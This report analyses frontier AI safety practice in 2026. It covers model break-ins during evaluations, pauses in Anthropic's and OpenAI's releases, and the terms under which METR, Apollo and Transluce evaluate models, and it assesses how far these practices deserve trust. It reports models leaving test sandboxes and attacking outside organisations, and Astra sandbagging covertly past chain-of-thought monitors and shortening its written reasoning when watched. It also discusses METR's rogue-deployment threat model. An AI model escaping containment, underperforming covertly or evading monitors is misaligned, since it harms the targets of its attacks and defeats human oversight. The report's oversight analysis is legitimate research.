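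The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes from the shared supplier that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain, not in four separate model failures. The supplier explains how the models got onto the internet, and one company's errors can evidently affect several developers at once, but this doesn't explain what the models did there. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12 per cent for Sonnet 5 to 82 per cent for Mythos 5 under the same conditions. The British incident involved the same model with a different tester. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal standards for testing and disclosure.

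### How far the correction restores trust

The sceptics have a good case here. The organisation that Opus 4.6 entered in January was not told until at least August, and the earliest victims of the other incidents waited from April to late July to be told. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but had reviewed only a sample of them for most tests, and it began a full search only because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in. Its first explanation was also wrong in a way that favoured Anthropic. The company blamed the set-up more than the model, and used that explanation to contrast itself favourably with OpenAI.

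In Anthropic's favor, it began to search before any victim had complained or any journalist had found the story. It published three incidents within a week of finding them. After further investigation, it reported a fourth and replaced its flattering explanation with an embarrassing one that included its own training mistake. It released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. The day after publishing the September assessment, it corrected two details, one of which had made the research model's break-in sound more extensive than it was. Anthropic could have said much less, as Google did about its own incidents.

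The correction is good evidence that Anthropic will report bad news about its models, but weaker evidence that it can judge those models quickly and accurately. Anthropic attributes the July error partly to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly. Publishing the facts quickly made sense because other developers could then check their own tests, as Anthropic urged them to do. But Anthropic didn't need to judge the models' motives as quickly, and could have left that question open until it had done the experiments.

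The September explanation is Anthropic's own account of its models, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company has therefore signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, which will last an initial eight weeks and can be extended by the two sides. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry, which confined METR to the agents' behaviour. They are also much broader than the terms of METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic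 could have vetoed its publication.

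## Releases and training runs held back because of test results

In the July break-ins, staff either misread the test results or acted on them too late. The developers' best answer is that at other times a company changed its plans before its model hurt anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI announced four such decisions between May 2025 and November 2026, and test results contributed to the first three.

| Model | Test result | Rule | What the company held back | What happened next |
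|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | People planning a bioweapon with its help scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet | Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections unless it could rule out the danger | Nothing; it released the model with filters and tighter security | Anthropic later treated stronger models as able to help make known weapons |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software | None | General release | In June, Anthropic put a newer model, Fable 5, on general release with filters against hacking |
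| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and later confirmed it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Some Astra work, the largest planned training run and the release | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None given | None | The start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | Anthropic planned to start in January 2027 |

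### Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Opus 4's score in the bioweapon trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but too close to the limit to rule out danger, and the policy put the burden of proof on the company. Because of the result, Anthropic released the model with added protections but did not delay it, announcing both on the same day.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the rule easier to meet by narrowing ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. The rule was not much of a constraint, because Anthropic could amend it just before it first applied. The change did not affect the filters, which do most to stop customers from misusing the model.

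Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to find and fix security flaws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The decision is good evidence that test results matter to the people who run Anthropic, since they chose to give up sales. But it is poor evidence that the results bind the company, because Anthropic could have put the model on general release without breaking its own policy.

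### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

Late on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. According to a White House official, OpenAI told the government voluntarily.

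The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's pause on Astra was narrower. Internal work continued if it met a new set of controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights, and OpenAI paused the work that did not yet meet them.

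Whether OpenAI's partial pause complied with the rule depends on how "specified" is interpreted. Read literally, the rule lets development resume once OpenAI has written down a standard, and OpenAI published a list of controls with the finding. The framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which is a reason to stop only the work that lacks them. The partial pause is therefore defensible. But Fortune (2026) described the policy as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, and a reader who took "halt" at face value would have expected more than a partial pause.

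It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the test result. The best-known part is a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI planned to release. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems, but it gave no dates for the pause. If the pause began on 21 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it was over by about 4 August, before the Astra finding.

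OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The hold lasted at least ten days, counting from OpenAI's announcement of it, and at most about five and a half weeks, if it began with the break-in. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

Two measures clearly follow from the Astra finding. OpenAI paused work that fell short of the new controls, and it extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The other measures may instead show that a break-in changes decisions, which is less impressive than showing that a test does.

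OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had not published a release date.

### The evidence before Astra's release

OpenAI used those weeks to find out whether Astra was at the Critical level. Its security experts had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had broken out of the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra gave an ordinary account full control within 12 hours.

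Irregular, the testing company whose exercises had accidentally given other models internet access, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One definition of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI had described success against one browser and one operating system. It could have used this gap to avoid the designation, but it put Astra at Critical anyway, which is the strongest point in its favour in this episode. However, the framework still allowed OpenAI to release Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient, so it had less reason to dispute the designation than if Critical had ruled out a release.

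The case for release was therefore a safeguard argument, and much of the evidence for it was good:

- Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.
- Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks, which the company then took steps to block.
- Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the forbidden target beside the hard hacking challenges in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did.
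- OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers.

In tests, monitoring worked less well on Astra than on the previous model, Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. The first stage of the monitor OpenAI uses in practice had access to the whole record but caught almost no cases from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

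This also weakens other parts of the system card. For instance, OpenAI's case that Astra is below Critical for biology assumes that the model was trying to do well on the tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) replies that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That is a reasonable answer for now. In a separate test, a monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every attack on the planted target. But in the same test, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading it, even without an instruction to hide anything. OpenAI's reply relies on Astra being well aligned, and the evidence for that comes partly from monitoring what the model writes.

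### Whether OpenAI moved the threshold

OpenAI did not rewrite its rule so that it could release Astra. The August and September announcements used the April 2025 definition of Critical, except that they dropped the words "tool-augmented" before "model", and the September announcement still linked to the old framework.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI described its safeguards for each stage of a model's life, but it had apparently not yet published a new framework.

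OpenAI has an innocent reason to rewrite the 2025 text, which required it to stop until it had specified a Critical standard but did not contain one. Critics had also found the old threshold too lenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the Critical level for cyberattacks "extremely high", and a model just below it could still have been very dangerous. The risk is that OpenAI will set the next threshold knowing roughly what its next models can do and how much a halt would cost.

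Earlier revisions give some grounds for this worry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but that under its 2025 policy it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old scale measured the risk remaining after safeguards, and a well-protected Astra might have met the old limit. OpenAI also justified Astra's release by its safeguards, not by what rivals had done. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the old form of its promise to pause, at about the time it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

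The people who apply the rules can also change. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### A delay without a test result

Anthropic decided in November to postpone pretraining its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay following up his September call for slower AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted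 better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. He added that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one.

The advantage of this delay over the other three decisions is that security work before training begins can prevent harm that a model would otherwise do before or during a capability test, as OpenAI's research model did in July. A test result comes too late to prevent such harm. But the delay is not evidence that test results constrain Anthropic, because Amodei cited no result or rule, and Anthropic could have chosen a lower standard.

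Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model suggests it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the 42-day wait. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

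The two judgements are compatible because they answer different questions. Amodei was comparing six weeks with the lead that one American developer has over another, which he put at rarely more than a few months. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it by waiting six weeks. Lifland was asking when dangerous AI will arrive, and one company's wait makes little difference to that. Neither figure measures whether the delay achieves Anthropic's stated purpose. If the weights are harder to steal in January, the delay will have made people safer even if the dangerous abilities arrive on almost the same day.

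Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. Lifland expects this to achieve more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They say the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

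### Releases ahead of the tests

Developers have also gone ahead before finishing the testing or the reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before any safety report and said it regarded the release as experimental. But people could use the experimental model for the same purposes as a finished one, which weakens that reply.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on an upcoming major model. Its sources also alleged that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. Tests on an earlier version can provide some evidence, but later training can change how the model behaves, so the developer has to show that the results still apply.

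Astra is a more recent example, documented in OpenAI's own system card. UK AISI had limited time with the model and could not complete its tests of whether monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. In the simpler tests it did finish, Astra kept its written reasoning within specified limits 93 per cent of the time when told to, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it does.

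OpenAI went ahead with the release and added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use the model with tools. The company acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or act too late. The unfinished tests would have helped show how well such a monitor works.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. These changes do not show that the release was a mistake, and a public list of corrections is better than silent edits. But anyone who decided to rely on Astra in its first week had a less cautious account of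 the alignment tests.

Anthropic's clearest case concerns internal use. In one of its published safety goals, in force until October 2026, the company said that the officer in charge of its scaling policy "can (and usually will)" allow staff to use a new model temporarily before the alignment audit is complete. Anthropic justified this by saying that staff had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time, and that it would examine these decisions in its public risk reports. It has since retired the goal while it reconsiders its alignment targets.

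### Results that nobody announces

An argument from the four announced decisions to a general trust in developers might run like this:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back, or added protections, because of test results.
2. So when a test result calls for restraint, these companies usually show it.

The first premise is true, with the reservations above about Astra, so evaluations are not only for show. But the conclusion is about how often developers act on results that warrant restraint. The public knows only some of the cases in which they acted, and not how many such results there were. One developer might act on 18 of 20 such results and another on 3 of 20, but if each announced three cases, their public records would look the same.

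The announced cases are probably unrepresentative, because companies have more reason to publicize a decision to hold a model back than a decision to proceed despite a worrying result. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful, which can help the company's reputation. Outsiders do not know, for example, how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected their safety advisers' recommendations.

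A few overridden warnings have become public, mostly because something went wrong later. In their accounts of the break-ins, Anthropic disclosed that it had chosen the more usable version of Mythos 5, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff had advised letting ExploitGym keep running. Both decisions might still be secret if the models had stayed inside their sandboxes.

Some tests produce no usable result. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR had no usable estimate of its time horizon. Doing so was probably harmless, but nobody would count it as a case in which a test failed to stop a release.

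To estimate how often test results constrain a company's decisions, outsiders would need a list of every time a model approached a threshold, showing what the advisers recommended, what the leaders decided, and which tests were still unfinished. They would also need a way to check that the list was complete.

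## Outside evaluators and the terms on which they work

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own decisions, and outsiders need their permission to see it. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its claims, therefore work under agreements with the companies they examine. These agreements set what the evaluators can see, how long they have, whether they are paid and who controls what they publish. The terms affect how much readers can learn from an outside report, because a favourable report means less if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

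The table compares four arrangements. In the last, staff from outside organisations work at OpenAI as embedded evaluators, with access to some internal models and records.

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing at OpenAI, on its terms of November 2025 | Early versions of a model; versions with fewer safeguards, or the chain of thought, where OpenAI thinks the test needs them | Often days, according to evaluators | OpenAI offers money or free use of its models; some evaluators decline | OpenAI must approve publication in writing |
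| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | The best internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about their use | About a month | METR's standard policy is to take none | Companies could withhold private information or leave unannounced, but had no right to approve the report |
| METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI, August 2026 | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and answers from staff | Six days | None | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
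| Embedded assessments at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training records and some staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Transluce takes none | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs its attestation for some findings; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |

### Testing before a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with pre-release testers. Testers may publish their research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. The terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information, and while a model is unreleased, so does everything testers discover by using it.

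OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its power of approval to those grounds. It has let unflattering work appear. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and still published how often the model cheated. Readers cannot find out whether OpenAI has ever refused to approve a report, because a tester who announced the refusal would probably be breaking the contract.

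OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but testers may still hope for another contract, and even unpaid testers need the company to invite them back.

Outside evaluators have complained about having too little time since at least 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 than it had for earlier OpenAI models, and expected that more elicitation effort would raise o3's scores. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates.

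Evaluators have since complained that they get days when they need weeks, face shared limits on access, and depend on the companies' goodwill. METR wrote that its own Sol review was not robust formal oversight, though a reader who sees METR's name in a system card could easily assume it was.

More time would not let outside evaluators find every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, and could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and evaluators cannot learn about these by questioning the model.

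### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt to examine companies instead of individual releases. METR asked what could go wrong with the AI agents that staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources, and a red-teaming exercise by one of its researchers inside Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

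METR mainly asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

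METR used the cautious word "plausibly" and did not report that any agents had done this. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without OpenAI's knowledge. The case does not fit the definition neatly, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but it makes METR's conclusion look reasonable and perhaps a little mild.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an important improvement on the terms for pre-release testing. The companies got a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

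METR openly acknowledges weaknesses in the rest of the arrangement. A company could silently leave the project until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies, which affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

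The silent exit could have distorted the report in two ways. First, a company with something to hide could leave without readers ever learning that it took part. This probably did little damage, since the four best-known American developers all stayed. Second, a company could stay and use the possibility of leaving as leverage, without ever mentioning it. An evaluator who has spent weeks on a company's evidence will hesitate to press for a disputed sentence if the company could withdraw the whole contribution.

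METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and a general conclusion about the industry can probably hold even if some detail is missing. The report is much less useful for deciding whether to trust one developer more than another, because METR deliberately avoided helping readers make that comparison.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders a closer look at a narrower subject. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR, the inquiry had seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The questions did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, or the earlier compromise of its internal systems.

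OpenAI was generous within those limits. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let the investigators run an unusually large amount of analysis, and made staff available for questions during a busy period. But the three investigators had only six days. If each had spent eight hours a day reading, together they could have given each transcript under nine minutes, and some transcripts recorded days of work by an agent. On that schedule, they had to rely on an AI model to do most of the reading.

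OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. When it did, the two sides looked for wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Correcting facts is harmless, but a company's embarrassment usually comes from emphasis and tone, and readers cannot compare the drafts to see whether the changes softened the report.

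The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was outside their task. The two reports came out on the same day, so a casual reader might have thought that one confirmed the other.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, after the details of the break-in became public, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas for testing and seven principles. One principle is that companies should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly give software makers this time, and it protects the public if the flaw is exploitable. The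 delay is less obviously justified when the finding is that a company did not follow its own policy.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training.

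All of these are useful, and Apollo's and METR's subjects are close to the problems that ordinary pre-release tests miss. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access. Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings as it goes.

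### What the signed terms allow

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, under which a tester needed written approval for everything. OpenAI and Apollo could still disagree about what may be redacted, because an unfavourable finding about training will nearly always rest on confidential information.

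Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and the agreed access doesn't cover the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

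A sensible reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken about projects they know only slightly. But the rule is strictest when the company disagrees with its own staff about what happened, and that is when an evaluator would most want an informal source.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether bad behaviour would be detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its own work an essential part of the agreement.

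Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will state which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Its staff will have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI had to approve each staff member first. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

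The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found in that model the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. In this respect the embedded terms are a step backwards from the August inquiry, which had no such rule and whose investigators described the internal research model's behaviour at length.

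### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The assessors did not get the access an employee has, at least in this first phase. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees from raising safety concerns.

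OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is a reasonable defence of pilot evaluations, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. But the defence does not explain why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced the agreements, it said they fulfilled the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge.

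On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo will have little evidence on the other matters it set out to assess, such as whether models have misbehaved when staff use them. OpenAI says the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. Both accounts may be true, since a company can provide all of these for a small part of one model's training.

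The dispute does show that one of the new terms works. The 2025 contracts made their own terms confidential, so Apollo could hardly have complained in public during the work.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

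In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian account of the announcement, Сизов (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

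Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides have defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Anthropic's terms differ most from OpenAI's in how evaluators learn things they did not know to ask about. An Anthropic engineer can mention a problem to METR in the corridor, while an OpenAI engineer may need to be on a list, and the remark may need an attestation. However, the comparison with banks makes Anthropic's arrangement, too, look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and can order the bank to change something, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave.

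Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face has good reason to evaluate models strictly, because a rival of Claude broke into its servers.

METR's first publications from its work with this kind of access came out on 5 November, and they show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That conclusion was awkward to publish about a company whose office METR works in, so it is better evidence of METR's independence than contract terms would be.

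Anthropic heavily redacted the accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, and those redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader power than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

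Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason for anyone who worries about a race to build dangerous AI, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction. METR's right to say that a redaction was unjustified may prove to be the most important of the October terms, and it will be most useful if METR publicly uses it at least once.

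An older review shows that a company can behave well even under bad terms. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had the power to veto their work but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the work. Another company, or the same one with more at stake, may not behave as well under such terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

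After the pledges but before the agreements were signed, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

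The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also told reporters they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

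Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules said. OpenAI does need such rules, because an evaluator with access to a company's most valuable secrets is a security risk, and so is an employee who decides alone what the evaluator should have. But a policy that is vague about talking to evaluators lets a company punish employees for being candid and claim that they were careless.

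Regardless of who was right, OpenAI employees who saw the evaluators' main contact lose a job after a dispute over communicating with the evaluators will probably wait for written permission before telling them anything worrying. This makes the approved lists and attestations in the November terms more restrictive than they look.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, went further and argued that the dismissals expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so writes as an advocate, but the argument depends only on OpenAI's power to investigate, judge and dismiss the people whom outsiders most need to hear from, not on the company having acted in bad faith.

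### Whether companies act on outside findings

Access is of little use if the company ignores what the evaluators find. The best attempt to measure whether companies act on these findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models.

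The researchers classified fewer than half of those findings, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent).

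Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of warnings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a flaw without crediting the people who found it would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed 60 of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 85 of the 179, or about 47 per cent, and the study's figure would be the same. Some findings may also have concerned models that the companies were about to retire.

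Still, the result damages the claim that outside testing keeps developers honest. A company gains from publicising its response to a warning, and writing a paragraph about what changed takes little effort. If companies were responding to most of these findings, more of them would probably have said so.

Developers can publish their responses to outside reviewers when they want to. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the most harm people could do by retraining the model. OpenAI changed the method in response, then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Extending this practice to warnings about risk would answer most of Casper's complaint.

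Governments did no better than companies. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy in some documented way, but only one had led to binding action.

### Rivals as evaluators

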